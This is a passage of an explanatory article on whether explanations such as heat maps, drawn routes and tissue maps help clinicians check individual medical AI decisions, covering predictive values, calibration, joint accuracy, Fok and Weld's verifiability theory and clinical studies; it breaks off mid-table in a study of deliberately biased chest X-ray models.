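# Do explanations that help clinicians check individual AI decisions make medical AI more reliable?

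## What a validated accuracy figure leaves unknown about one patient

Diagnostic AI systems take data about a patient, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of a mole or a set of blood results, and give advice in the form of a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation. Usually, a clinician receives this advice and then makes the decision. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant arrangement.

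Developers normally validate a medical AI system before it reaches a clinic by running it on a large set of cases with known answers and counting how often it is right. This gives its aggregate accuracy across those cases, but a clinician has to decide whether its advice about one particular patient is right. Researchers in explainable AI try to close this gap by presenting the advice with an explanation of why the system gave it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues note in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) that many authors now assert that high-risk fields such as healthcare require these explanations.

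Experiments can test whether explanations help clinicians check individual AI decisions. If they do, clinicians who see an explanation should accept correct advice more often, and reject wrong advice more often, than clinicians who see the advice alone. Liking the system better or feeling surer of it would not show that the explanations help with checking.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the flagged patient

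*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. At two in the morning, an early-warning algorithm flags a ward patient for possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient has no fever and looks well, and the algorithm has produced three such alerts during the shift. Someone has seconds to decide whether to believe the alert. How much would it help that person to know the algorithm's validation results?

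The two standard figures are sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the system does not flag. If a system scores 90% on both and is used on 1,000 patients, 5% of whom have the disease, it flags 45 of the 50 patients with the disease and 95 of the 950 without it. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is therefore about 32% (45 of 140). The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the disease, is 99.4% (855 of 860).

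A flag from this "90% accurate" system is right only 32% of the time because only 5% of the patients have the disease. Many people find this surprising. If half the patients had the disease, the same system would produce 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, and a flag would be right 90% of the time. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, while predictive values change with how common the disease is. *Evaluating the Test Characteristics of a Prototype for AI-Assisted Radiographic Detection*, which tested a dental X-ray tool on more than 8,000 individual teeth, found low positive predictive values for some conditions and suggests their rarity as a likely reason.

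A flag raises a patient's probability of having the condition from 5% to 32%, which may well justify a blood test. But a clinician can't tell from the validation figures which 45 of the 140 flagged patients have it. To do better than accepting every flag, the clinician needs other information from the patient, another test, or perhaps an explanation of what triggered the flag.

All of this assumes that the validated figures still hold in the hospital that bought the system, and they may not. Abdelqader and colleagues describe an outside check of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use. In that check, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

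### Weak subgroups inside a good average

The calculation also assumed that the system works equally well on everybody. Suppose instead that its sensitivity is 95% for four-fifths of the patients who have the disease and 70% for the remaining fifth. The overall sensitivity is still 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, but a sick patient in the smaller group has a 30% risk of a missed diagnosis, compared with 5% for the others.

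*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that very many of the cases of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) that it missed had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment for pneumothorax and is easy to see on an X-ray, so a model can do well on the label "pneumothorax" partly by detecting drains.

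The team then labelled the drains by hand and measured the model's performance separately for patients with and without one. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mainly reflected performance on treated patients rather than on untreated patients, whose lives are at risk.

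A hip-fracture model in the same paper had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall and 90.0% on subtle fractures, which made up 38 of the 643 cases. This is a much milder failure, but subtle fractures are presumably where a tired doctor most wants help.

One remedy is to publish results by subgroup, and Abdelqader and colleagues ask for this by age, sex, ethnicity, site and several other attributes. It works only for groups that somebody has recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that dividing the data this way cannot reveal failures that depend on properties of the image signal, which clinical records leave out. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes a similar limitation of relying on whatever metadata developers have. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried using a clustering algorithm to find the groups. It separated the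 chest films with drains from those without quite well, but did not find a useful division in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

Better subgroup reporting would reveal some dangerous systems before anyone used them. Clinicians still would not know whether a system was right about a particular patient, because it is sometimes wrong even within a well-described subgroup.

### What a confidence score adds

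Many systems attach a probability to each piece of advice, which, unlike a single accuracy figure, varies from patient to patient. This probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the outcome occurs. For example, of every 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 should have or develop the condition (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*).

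A system can rank patients well and still give them inaccurate risk estimates. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. The second model overestimated risk. If treatment started at a 20% risk, the first would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second 206.

Calibrated confidence scores show a clinician which pieces of advice are more likely to be wrong, which a single accuracy figure cannot do. Suppose a system gives 1,000 pieces of advice, 90% of them right, and marks half as 99% certain and half as 81% certain. If those scores are calibrated, about 5 of the 100 errors are in the first half and 95 in the second, so a clinician with little time can focus on checking the second half. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware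 risk stratification* reports a similar pattern in coronary artery disease. Among patients the model classed as low-risk, those with low-confidence predictions went on to have considerably more events than those with high-confidence ones.

The clinician still cannot tell which 95 of the 500 doubtful cases are the errors. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) illustrate this problem in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* with a five-year risk of death of 0.3. The model's users should expect 30 of 100 people with the same characteristics to die within five years and 70 to live, but they do not know which group their patient will be in. Calibration can also hide differences between subgroups. If a system marks 100 cases as 90% certain, and it is right in 76 of 80 cases of one kind and 14 of 20 of another, it is right in 90 of the 100 and therefore appears well calibrated.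 Ruling this out would require the probabilities to be right for every combination of patient characteristics, a standard that Van Calster and colleagues call "utopic".

The probability is also an estimate, and an unreliable one for kinds of patients the developers had few examples of. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5% or more. The standard calculation put his risk at 5.1%. When they allowed for uncertainty in the model's parameters, his average risk was 4.7%, so he would no longer choose the biopsy.

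### The main kinds of explanation

An explanation is information about the case at hand that a clinician can check against what they already see and know. For images, the most common kind is the heat map, which colours the regions that are supposed to have influenced the output most. Papers also call it a saliency map, or GradCAM after one popular technique. The software typically calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the image to match, though some systems draw a box around the region instead. Nicolson and colleagues observe that a heat map shows where the model was sensitive but not what it was sensitive to. A bright patch over the lower left lung is equally consistent with a system that has detected pneumonia there and one that is reacting to a wire crossing the same spot.

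Systems that work from measurements usually come with a list of the features that contributed most to each output. A sepsis alert might list a high lactate level, a rising breathing rate and the patient's age. The clinician may know that one of those values is a laboratory error or has a cause other than sepsis.

A similar-case explanation shows earlier images with known labels that the model treats as similar to the current one. Nicolson and colleagues built such a system to estimate the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image of its head. It matches parts of the new image to parts of its training images, on the principle that a foetus that looks like earlier 30-week foetuses is probably about 30 weeks old.

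A written rationale gives reasons in sentences, now often generated by a language model. Unlike a heat map, it can name findings and connect them to a diagnosis, but Abdelqader and colleagues warn that a fluent paragraph can still be wrong. Less common forms include counterfactual explanations, which are altered images that would have produced a different output, and concept-based explanations, which relate the output to features that clinicians have names for.

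Any of these explanations may lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. Nicolson and colleagues cite work showing that many saliency methods produce maps that do not depend on the underlying model. Even a faithful explanation may not help a clinician with verification, which means establishing whether the advice is correct with less work than solving the case from scratch.

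### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system will help them reach their goal, while reliance is the observable influence of the system's advice on their decision. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by looking at what people decide after getting the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a doctor short of time may follow a system that he or she does not much believe in. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, conclude that trust scores do not measure whether people rely on a system in the right cases.

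In the ultrasound study, clinicians' confidence scores alone give a more favourable picture of the explanations than the full results do. Ten clinicians estimated foetal age from 65 images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, then with the estimate and its explanation. Adding the explanation raised their confidence in their own answers slightly but statistically significantly, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Their agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.30 to 3.00, and the share of their estimates that matched the model's went from 70% to 73%, but neither change was significant. With only ten participants, the study could not rule out a modest effect on trust or on how often their estimates matched the model's.

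People can also rely on an AI in the wrong cases. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Correct reliance (papers usually say "appropriate reliance") means avoiding both, so it can't be measured by how often people follow the AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. All their final decisions are right if they overrule the AI only when it is wrong, but just a third are right if they overrule it only when it is right.

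### Joint accuracy

A short formula connects these behaviours to the outcome that matters to patients, which is how often the clinician's final decision is right. Call that joint accuracy. The advice is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Let *h* be the share of right final decisions after right advice, and *w* the share of right final decisions after wrong advice. Adding the two routes to a right decision gives:

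joint accuracy = *p·h* + (1 − *p*)·*w*

For yes-or-no decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues arrive at the same sum by adding correct adherence and correct overriding. In these decisions, *w* is the share of wrong advice that the clinician rejects. With many possible diagnoses, a clinician can reject a wrong answer and settle on another wrong one, so it is safer to define *w* by the final decision.

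Berger and colleagues split *h* and *w* further, into what the clinician knew beforehand and what the advice changed. They assume that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. A clinician can then be right after wrong advice only by starting with the right answer and keeping it, so *w* cannot be higher than the clinician's unaided accuracy on those cases. An explanation might conceivably raise that limit, if a visibly bad reason made a clinician reconsider an answer the AI shared. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, four of them medical, people who disagreed with right advice adopted it only 34% of the time. When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time.

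The hope in giving clinicians AI advice is complementary performance, where the two together are more accurate than either alone. But they can also be less accurate together than either alone. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives a hypothetical example in which a person is right 60% of the time and a decision aid is right 70% of the time. The person accepts the advice in half the cases, with no skill in choosing which. In the other half, the time spent considering the advice lowers the person's own accuracy to 40%, so their joint accuracy across all cases is 55%.

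Now suppose that clinicians who see the bare advice decide correctly in 90% of cases when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. An explanation makes the advice more convincing, so *h* rises to 0.93 and *w* falls to 0.30. The result depends on how good the AI is:

| AI accuracy (*p*) | Joint accuracy, advice alone | Joint accuracy, advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 86.7% |
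| 80% | 82.0% | 80.4% |
| 70% | 78.0% | 74.1% |

The gains and losses balance when the AI is about 87% accurate. Above that, the small gains from its frequent correct advice outweigh the large losses from its infrequent wrong advice.

A trial of the system in the 90% row would correctly find that explanations reduced errors, from 140 per 1,000 cases to 133. But of the 100 cases in which the AI is wrong, clinicians get 50 right without explanations and only 30 right with them. If the decision is yes or no, clinicians without explanations accept 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, a difference of 40 points. With explanations they accept 93% and 70%, a difference of 23 points. They become worse at telling right advice from wrong, but make fewer errors overall because they agree more often with a system that is usually right.

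Schoeffer and colleagues give a starker hypothetical example in which an AI is right 70% of the time and two interventions each raise joint accuracy from 50% to 60%. People given the first intervention follow the AI in only 30% of cases, always when it is right, and catch all its errors. People given the second follow it in 90% of cases and catch none of its errors. The two interventions would look equally effective to anyone who measured only accuracy.

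An explanation can raise average accuracy while lowering it for a hidden subgroup. Suppose, as before, that the AI's 90% accuracy averages 95% for four-fifths of patients and 70% for the rest, and that clinicians respond to its advice in the same way in both groups. The explanation then raises joint accuracy from 88.0% to 89.9% for the larger group and lowers it from 78.0% to 74.1% for the smaller one. A study that published only the average would report a gain of 0.7 points. Readers could not tell from that figure that accuracy had fallen for a fifth of patients, and without separate figures for *h* and *w* they would have no reason to suspect it.

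## When an explanation lets a person check an answer

An explanation can help a clinician tell right advice from wrong only if it leads to a different conclusion when the advice is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) builds a theory on this requirement, in which an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice.

Experiments on whether explanations help people use AI advice seem to contradict each other. In some, people did better with explanations, but the AI was much more accurate than they were, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have raised their scores. In others, explanations made no difference. In a few, people given explanations did better than either they or the AI did alone.

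### A route through the maze

In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI predicts whether a maze has a route from its entrance to its exit. Someone who sees only the answer "yes" must either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws its route, the person can trace it to check whether it crosses a wall. They can accept the answers whose routes cross no walls and work on the other mazes themselves. The person and the AI together can then do better than either would alone, even if the AI is the weaker solver.

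Computer scientists call a solution of this kind a certificate. Suppose someone wants to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking a finished one only requires looking at each connection once.

Fok and Weld cite a similar finding by the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues, who studied groups solving mathematical puzzles. A group needed only one member with the right answer, provided that member could demonstrate it to the rest. Demonstrating an answer requires four conditions. The group must share a system of concepts, and the available information must be enough to settle the question. Members who could not solve the problem must know enough to recognise a solution, and the member who solved it must have the ability, motivation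 and time to explain it.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran the maze experiment with people recruited online. Participants chose the true exit from four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw its route drawn on the maze. In mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, seeing the route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers.

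Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by the effort that checking takes. A drawn route saves hardly any work in a small maze, which is easy to solve anyway, but it saves a lot in a large one. The effort of reading the explanation matters too. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as people who had no explanation. When the experimenters coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

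The design made explanations more useful for checking answers than they usually are in practice. Every right answer came with a valid route and every wrong answer with a route through a wall, so a participant who spotted the crossing knew for certain that the answer was wrong.

### One-sided and partial checks

In Fok and Weld's own version of the maze, the explanation can confirm the answer "yes" but not the answer "no". A valid route proves that the maze can be solved. A route that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze is unsolvable, since another route may work. If the AI answers "no", it has no route to draw, and the person can confirm the answer only by searching the maze.

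The explanation can also be partial. If the AI drew only 90% of the route, the person would have to find the rest, but that is still much less work than solving the whole maze. Fok and Weld think a partial explanation could be enough to improve the final decisions, because it only needs to make checking easy enough to be worth doing.

A small change in the question can remove the benefit. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest. A route to the exit it chose doesn't show whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help. It probably would, but the person would still have to trust that no shorter routes existed.

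Explanations of the same type can differ in whether they let a person check an answer. Fok and Weld compare two systems that both highlight a passage of text. One is asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm, which is enough to confirm the answer. The other judges whether a film review is favourable and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review later calls the film terrible, so a reader who looks only at the highlights will accept a wrong answer.

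### Reasons that mislead

Most explanations in medicine are more like the film review than the maze. They give some indication of how the system reached its advice, and the clinician has to judge from this whether the advice is sound. Sometimes the reason is so bad that the clinician can see the advice can't be trusted. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan and highlights an artefact outside the lung.

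They doubt that this happens often enough to help much. A system can be wrong for a plausible reason. For example, it might highlight a real shadow in the lung and label the shadow as cancer when it is an old scar. A clinician who checks whether the highlighted region looks relevant will find that it does, and may then become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

A system can also be right for a bad reason. For example, the chest X-ray model that partly relied on chest drains might produce a heat map centred on the drain. That would expose a poor way of detecting a pneumothorax, but a patient with a drain quite likely has a pneumothorax, so a clinician who rejected the model's advice would often be wrong. A more careful clinician would disregard the model's reason and read the X-ray from scratch, but then the explanation would have saved no work.

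### Whether the reasons must be the real ones

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's verifiability matters more than its faithfulness, which is the aim of much research on explanations. They point out that people often reach an answer by intuition and construct a justification afterwards. The justification does not describe how they found the answer, but if it is a sound proof, someone else can still use it to check the answer. A complete list of the weights in a large linear model, by contrast, would be perfectly faithful but would not help anyone check a single prediction.

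This argument is convincing for certificates, because whether a route through a maze is valid doesn't depend on how the AI found it. It is less convincing for explanations that work by exposing bad reasons. The artefact outside the lung counts against the cancer diagnosis only if the system used it. If the heat map has little to do with what the model computed, the clinician has learned nothing about the diagnosis and may reject good advice. Since few medical explanations amount to certificates, faithfulness matters more in medicine than Fok and Weld's ranking suggests. They accept that faithful explanations help developers find faults and help users learn over time what a system is good at.

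### The table of 29 study entries

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 entries from published experiments. For each they record whether the explanation enabled verification and whether people and AI reached complementary performance:

| Fok and Weld's judgement | Complementary performance | Complementary performance, but also without explanations | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
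| Explanation enables verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation does not enable verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The five successes were in maze solving, two factual question-answering tasks, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people worked through in conversation with an AI. The 21 failures include predicting reoffending, income and apartment prices, where the explanations were mostly lists of important features. In the three entries in the middle column, people given only the AI's answer and its confidence also reached complementary performance, so it can't be attributed to the explanations.

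The theory fits the results perfectly, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification after they knew which experiments had succeeded, and they describe no independent raters. Some of their decisions could have gone the other way. They judged that written reasons enabled verification for one set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, where people could question the AI, but not for another set, where people could not. They also judged that written reasons did not enable verification in a logical reasoning task, although people can often check a logical argument step by step.

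The entry for the maze experiment is also open to question. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people were more accurate in large mazes when they saw the drawn route than when they saw only the AI's answer, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis. No group solved the test mazes without the AI, so the comparison does not establish that people did better with the AI than alone.

Only one of the 29 entries is clinical, a study of sepsis treatment whose explanations listed important features, and it is among the failures. Elsewhere in their paper, Fok and Weld cite experiments on choosing antidepressants and classifying liver cancer, but the table leaves them out. The table is therefore decent evidence that lists of features rarely produce complementary performance, but it provides very little evidence about clinicians.

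A fairer test would establish how checkable an explanation is before anyone knew whether it had improved decisions. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, have proposed a measure that might help, designed for the justifications that language models give with their answers. Raters judge whether an answer is right, either from the answer alone or with the justification. The measure sorts answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the judgement from the answer alone was right. It then averages, with equal weight, the share of correct judgements that raters made with the justification in each group:

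*v*<sub>bal</sub> = ¼ (*v*<sub>FP</sub> + *v*<sub>TN</sub> + *v*<sub>FN</sub> + *v*<sub>TP</sub>)

Without the justification, raters had accepted some wrong answers (FP) and rejected others (TN), and had accepted some right answers (TP) and rejected others (FN). Someone who accepts every answer after reading its justification scores 1 in both groups of right answers and 0 in both groups of wrong ones. Their overall score is 0.5, the same as guessing, however accurate the model is.

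Zhu and colleagues mostly used language models as raters. The more accurate a model was, the lower its justifications tended to score, mainly because raters found it harder to detect its wrong answers. They also asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the model's justification and 80.9% with it. This study was small, and the students were good at the problems anyway. Still, the written justifications did not help even in mathematics, the standard example of a subject in which one person can prove an answer to another. Zhu and colleagues' measure alone would not test Fok and Weld's theory, because it counts the correct judgements that verifiability is supposed to produce. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure explanations with one group of people and predict how another group would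 decide.

*In Search of Verifiability* may also set too high a standard for explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value by the information it adds to what the person already has. It estimates this by comparing how well an ideal decision-maker could do using people's own judgements, with and without the explanation. In a study where people classified the sentiment of texts, the ideal decision-maker could do nearly as well without the explanation, so it is unsurprising that explanations helped little. In a study where people tried to detect deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions.

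Fok and Weld's table lists detecting deceptive reviews as a task without verification or complementary performance (people and AI together doing better than either alone). The two findings are compatible, because outperforming people who have no explanations is easier than outperforming both people alone and AI alone. A hospital that has already decided to keep clinicians in charge may care more about the easier standard. An explanation could help clinicians meet it by giving them useful evidence, even if that evidence did not settle whether the AI's advice was right.

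### Reliance judged by outcome or by strategy

Fok and Weld call correct reliance "outcome-graded reliance" and object that nobody can apply this standard until the outcome is known. Suppose an AI makes the same prediction for two identical loan applications, and one applicant repays while the other defaults. A loan officer who follows the AI in both cases has relied on it correctly once and incorrectly once, although nothing distinguished the two cases when the officer decided.

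Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means accepting the AI's advice when the AI is expected to do better than the person, and rejecting it otherwise. If the AI is right 99.999% of the time and an uncertain person 60% of the time, accepting its advice is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. The expectation depends on what the person knows. If they know only the two track records, they will always follow the more accurate party, and so can never do better than it. Knowing when the AI tends to fail can help them do better, as when an experienced photographer overrides automatic exposure in snow.

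Another of their examples concerns two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%. They receive advice from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them tell perfectly when it is right. They accept its advice in those cases and otherwise solve the problem themselves. Their expected accuracies are:

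Avery: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

Blake: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55%

Avery and Blake both have essentially perfect outcome-graded reliance, but Blake is wrong almost half the time. In the formula for joint accuracy, *p* is 0.10 and *h* is 1 for both, while *w* is 0.80 for Avery and 0.50 for Blake. Reporting *w* as the share of correct final decisions therefore shows a difference that a reliance score would not.

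Strategy-graded reliance is the fairer standard for judging one clinician's decision about one patient, but it is less useful for testing explanations. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a clinician is right 80% of the time, and the clinician can't tell which cases the AI gets wrong, the best strategy is to accept every AI answer, which catches no errors. Researchers who know the right answers can count how many errors clinicians catch with and without an explanation, and luck averages out over enough cases.

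### Polyps and missing boxes

Fok and Weld's theory also applies to colonoscopy, which they do not discuss. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. *Trial protocol for COLO-DETECT* describes a detection system called GI Genius, which draws a green box around a possible abnormality on the monitor and sounds an alert. The endoscopist can then look more closely and decide whether to ignore the spot, sample it or remove it.

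Like the drawn route, the box makes the answer easier to check, because looking at one marked spot is easier than searching the whole bowel. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists* that endoscopists also raise false alarms, suspecting a polyp where there is none. A closer look can correct both their mistakes and the system's.

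The trial results fit the theory. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* describes a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients. With AI assistance, the share of patients in whom endoscopists found an adenoma rose by 20% in relative terms, and the share of adenomas they missed fell by 55%. The examination took nine seconds longer on average. In a multi-centre trial, *A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps*, assistance raised sensitivity, and specificity was 100% both with and without it. But these trials compared colonoscopy with and without the whole system, and the box is both the advice and the means of checking it, so they do not isolate the effect of an explanation.

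It is also easier for an endoscopist to see that the box contains a polyp than to judge whether the polyp needs to be removed. In the 28 trials, removals of hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless, rose by 39%. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* suggests that this may be because AI has limited ability to distinguish them from adenomas.

A missing box doesn't show that there is no polyp. *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems* tested five systems on recorded colonoscopies. Each system put a box on 99% or 100% of the polyps at some point, but in only 51% to 68% of the frames that contained one. The systems also can't mark polyps that the camera never films. *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps* distinguishes polyps that endoscopists miss because that part of the bowel wall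 never came into view from polyps that were in view but went unrecognised. Boxes can help only with the second kind, and when there is no box the endoscopist still has to do the whole search.

Endoscopists still have to check each box, even when checking is easy. *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* describes false alarms as common but usually brief, and notes that the benefit in practice depends on endoscopists keeping the system on and responding to it. This may partly explain why, as *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* reports, studies of routine practice have raised doubts about whether the gains in trials carry over.

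### Tissue maps of the retina

A retinal system that De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues published in 2018 seemed to explain its diagnoses unusually well. It analyses optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. One algorithm turns the scan into a coloured map of tissues and signs of disease, such as pockets of fluid, and another makes the diagnosis from that map. The map is therefore a step in reaching the diagnosis, unlike a heat map calculated afterwards, and an eye specialist can compare it with the scan.

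*Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 30 optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Each optometrist diagnosed ten cases without AI, ten with the AI's diagnosis and ten with both the diagnosis and the map. The researchers deliberately included many cases in which the AI was wrong or undecided, so the results do not reflect its normal accuracy.

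| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final diagnosis, all cases | 81% | 75% | 68% |
| Right final diagnosis when the AI was right | – | 95% (199 of 210) | 83% (174 of 210) |
| Right final diagnosis when the AI was wrong | – | 28% (25 of 90) | 33% (30 of 90) |

The optometrists did worse with the map than with the diagnosis alone, because they more often rejected correct advice. When the AI was wrong, the map had no statistically significant effect on how often they agreed with the AI. Yet they reported trusting the AI more when they had the map.

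Two cases suggest what went wrong. In one, the AI correctly called an eye normal, but the map marked small areas of epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of tissue on the retina, and seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed that condition. The people who labelled scans to train the mapping algorithm had marked every trace of membrane, including traces no doctor would treat. In the other case, the AI correctly diagnosed dry macular degeneration, but the map marked possible pockets of fluid, and 11 optometrists diagnosed the wet form. The optometrists could check whether a marked feature was on the scan, but not whether it should affect the diagnosis.

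This result is a reason for caution about the maps, but it is not firm. All the optometrists saw the same ten cases with maps, and Carmichael and colleagues had matched these to different patients in the other formats, so the ten may have been harder. When the AI was right, the optometrists gave 25 fewer right answers with maps than with the diagnosis alone. The two cases above, compared with their matches, account for 16 of those 25. Carmichael and colleagues add that even specialists might disagree with the reference diagnosis in both cases.

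### Outcomes that nobody can check yet

When an AI system draws a box around a possible polyp in the bowel, a clinician can find out what it is by looking more closely or ordering a laboratory test. A prognosis cannot be checked this way when it is made, because it concerns something that has not happened yet. Fok and Weld argue that when outcomes are partly random, no explanation can fully verify a prediction. Their example is predicting whether a convicted person will reoffend, but the same is true of predicting whether a patient will survive.

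Riley and colleagues give the example of a 30% risk of death within five years. Suppose nothing anyone could measure today would distinguish the patients who will die from those who will live. In Laughlin's terms, the available information is then not enough to settle the question. The most accurate prediction for each patient is survival, which will be wrong for 30 in every 100, and no explanation can reduce that number.

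An explanation can still expose a faulty input. If a risk estimate depends heavily on a blood result, the clinician can find out whether the laboratory mixed up the samples. But the clinician can't check at the bedside whether 30% is the right figure for this patient. Testing such estimates requires following many similar patients for five years, and the result is another group average.

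## Hospital physicians shown a biased model with heat maps

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) built models with known faults and tested them with 457 American clinicians, half of whom saw heat maps that exposed the faults. Those clinicians made nearly as many mistakes as the ones who saw no heat maps. The heat maps ought to have helped, because the clinicians only had to notice that the highlighted region had nothing to do with the disease, much as in Fok and Weld's lung cancer example, where a system highlights an artefact outside the lung.

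### Three built-in biases

The participants were hospitalists (doctors who specialise in treating inpatients), nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they completed an online study with nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs can't keep their blood gases at safe levels. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged separately how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting obstruction of the airways) were each causing the respiratory failure, since a patient can have more than one of these diseases.

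Two vignettes had no AI input, to establish how accurate the clinicians were on their own. Six showed a model's scores, from 0 to 100, for each of the three diseases. The study randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the scores alone and 226 to see them with heat maps. Three of these six vignettes used a standard model and three used a deliberately biased one, but participants did not know which they were seeing. The remaining vignette gave a hypothetical colleague's opinion instead.

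The trial's registration, reproduced in trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biases, and each participant encountered only one. One model always gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over. Another always gave a high heart failure score to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. A third always gave a high COPD score when the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each biased model's scores for the other two diseases came from the standard model.

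These faults imitate the shortcuts that models learn by accident, such as detecting chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, gives another example in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may learn to treat being female as a sign of lower risk.

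Clinicians saw a heat map with every score above 50, including the biased scores, because the biases always pushed scores up. Scores below 50 had no heat map, so clinicians got no explanation of why the model rated a disease as unlikely.

The university's article reproduces two of the maps. On the X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's map highlights part of the lung. On the X-ray of a patient without pneumonia, the biased model's map highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae. The researchers had trained this model to predict age, which shows in the density of the bones, and then presented its output as a pneumonia score. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, that the team thought the fault was obvious in such maps and had expected participants to notice it and disregard the score.

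### Accuracy in each group

Without AI, the clinicians made the right judgement 73.0% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 68.3% to 77.8%. The table gives the four results with AI:

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scores | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
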